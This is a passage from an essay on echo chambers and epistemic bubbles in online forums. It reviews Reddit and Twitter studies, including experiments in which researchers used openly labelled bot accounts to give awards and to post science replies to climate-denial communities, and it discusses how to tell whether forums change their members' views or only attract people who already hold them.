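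If the same thing happens on a political forum, members who express popular views would get more replies and stay longer, and the forum would gradually fill with people who agree. But encouragement doesn't always work. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 Reddit users and sent some of them symbolic awards with messages praising their logic, empathy or integrity. The awards didn't make people more active. Activity seemed to fall when a bot gave the award and said that the recipient had won a lottery, but the study made so many comparisons that this could be chance.

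Earlier research on Reddit had a different result. Wachs and colleagues cite an experiment in which awards made people post more and write posts more like the one that had won. This suggests that approval can change what people write, which is closer to what a critic of online communities would expect. Oda and colleagues avoided politics and other sensitive subjects, so their experiment can't show how people respond when a group they care about praises their opinions.

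### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a community can lose touch with other opinions. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear other views, often by accident. Someone who hears about encryption only from programmer friends may never have come across a detective's argument. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them.

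What would help people depends on whether they are in a bubble or an echo chamber. Showing people in a bubble what they have missed may be enough to burst it. People in an echo chamber expect outsiders to disagree and already have an explanation, such as that scientists are corrupt, so hearing from a scientist may confirm what they have been told. They may be applying Bayes' rule correctly but starting from a mistaken view of whom to trust.

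*Characterizing the Anti-Vaxxers' Reply Behavior on Social Media* (Miyazaki and Tanaka, 2021) found that vaccine opponents on Twitter replied to people outside their own group more often than others did. The people they replied to tended to have many followers and included scientists, policymakers and journalists. The opponents' replies were more toxic than those of neutral or pro-vaccine accounts. The anti-mask sites in the citation study had clearly seen the other side's research, since they made about 15% of the citations to papers in the pro-mask group and warned readers about supposed flaws in such research.

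In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions*, Zhong, Phadke and colleagues (2025) tried to bring outside evidence into communities that reject it. In 2023 they posted polite replies in r/climateskeptics, which has about 43,000 subscribers, and r/conspiracy, from Reddit accounts whose profiles identified them as bots. The replies used the communities' own vocabulary, and some linked to scientific sources.

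The researchers analysed 42 relevant replies. People who denied climate change often asked for evidence when a reply had no link. When a reply included a link, 13 of the 19 original posters responded positively and discussed the details. But they read the sources to find weaknesses, and nobody changed their mind about the climate. One wrote, "There is no consensus, only bought-off scientists." Another complained that an article on sea levels used "weasel words" such as "could" and "most likely", which careful scientists would use.

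This is close to Nguyen's description of an echo chamber, because the deniers wanted evidence but had a reason to discount the people who produced it. The discussions also included opposing voices, as 15 of the 72 participants accepted climate change and some defended the science.

However, r/climateskeptics also banned several of the researchers' accounts, and its moderators gave no explanation and didn't answer questions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the community was rejecting scientific evidence from outside. The moderators might equally have been tired of automated accounts that sometimes replied off topic. Many of the replies in r/conspiracy were irrelevant because members used the same words in other senses. The study was also small, and without a comparison group it can't show whether a human visitor would have fared better.

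Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. Privacy forums have learned to doubt intelligence chiefs, partly because James Clapper gave Congress a false answer about mass surveillance. Someone who sees only that members dismiss what officials say might take these forums for echo chambers. To judge whether the distrust is justified, an observer would have to ask whether members have evidence against that particular source, and whether any evidence could restore their trust.

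### Changing members or collecting them?

Two members of the same community may agree because the community persuaded them, or because they joined for the same reason. Many of the most striking pictures of online division don't show which explanation applies.

*#EpiTwitter* (2024) mapped retweets among 845 accounts belonging to public health experts and "pseudo-experts" during the pandemic, and found two tightly knit groups with few links between them. People usually retweet what they agree with, so a map of retweets would show two groups even if everyone read both sides. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms, in which users engaged more with news that matched a platform's dominant politics. We would expect the same pattern if conservatives and liberals chose different platforms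 and nobody's opinions changed.

The Facebook groups are harder to classify. Members taught newcomers to read data in ways that favoured the group's conclusions, which Lee and colleagues call "a method of political radicalization". But someone who joins a group opposed to mask rules probably opposes them already. The researchers didn't measure how much newcomers trusted health agencies when they joined, so the lessons may have given people better arguments for a distrust they already had.

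The experiments with votes show that votes influence people, because chance decided which comments or people received them. The votes changed how people rated a comment, how believable they found a post or whether they came back. None of the experiments measured whether people came to trust epidemiologists less or cryptographers more. Believing one post slightly more because others liked it is a much smaller change than coming to distrust a profession, although hundreds of posts over several years could have a larger effect.

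To test whether a forum changes its members' views or attracts people who already hold them, researchers could compare what the same people wrote about an authority before and after joining, and do the same for similar people who never joined. If new members were already hostile to the police and didn't become more so, the forum would mostly be attracting people who shared its views. If they arrived with ordinary opinions and drifted towards the regulars' views, while the comparison group's views didn't change, that would be good evidence of influence. Researchers would also need to follow those who left, because if dissenters leave, the average view of the remaining members can shift even when nobody has changed their mind.

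Changes in a forum's rules could provide another test. If moderators suddenly banned a popular source, researchers could check a year later whether members trusted it less or just read it elsewhere.
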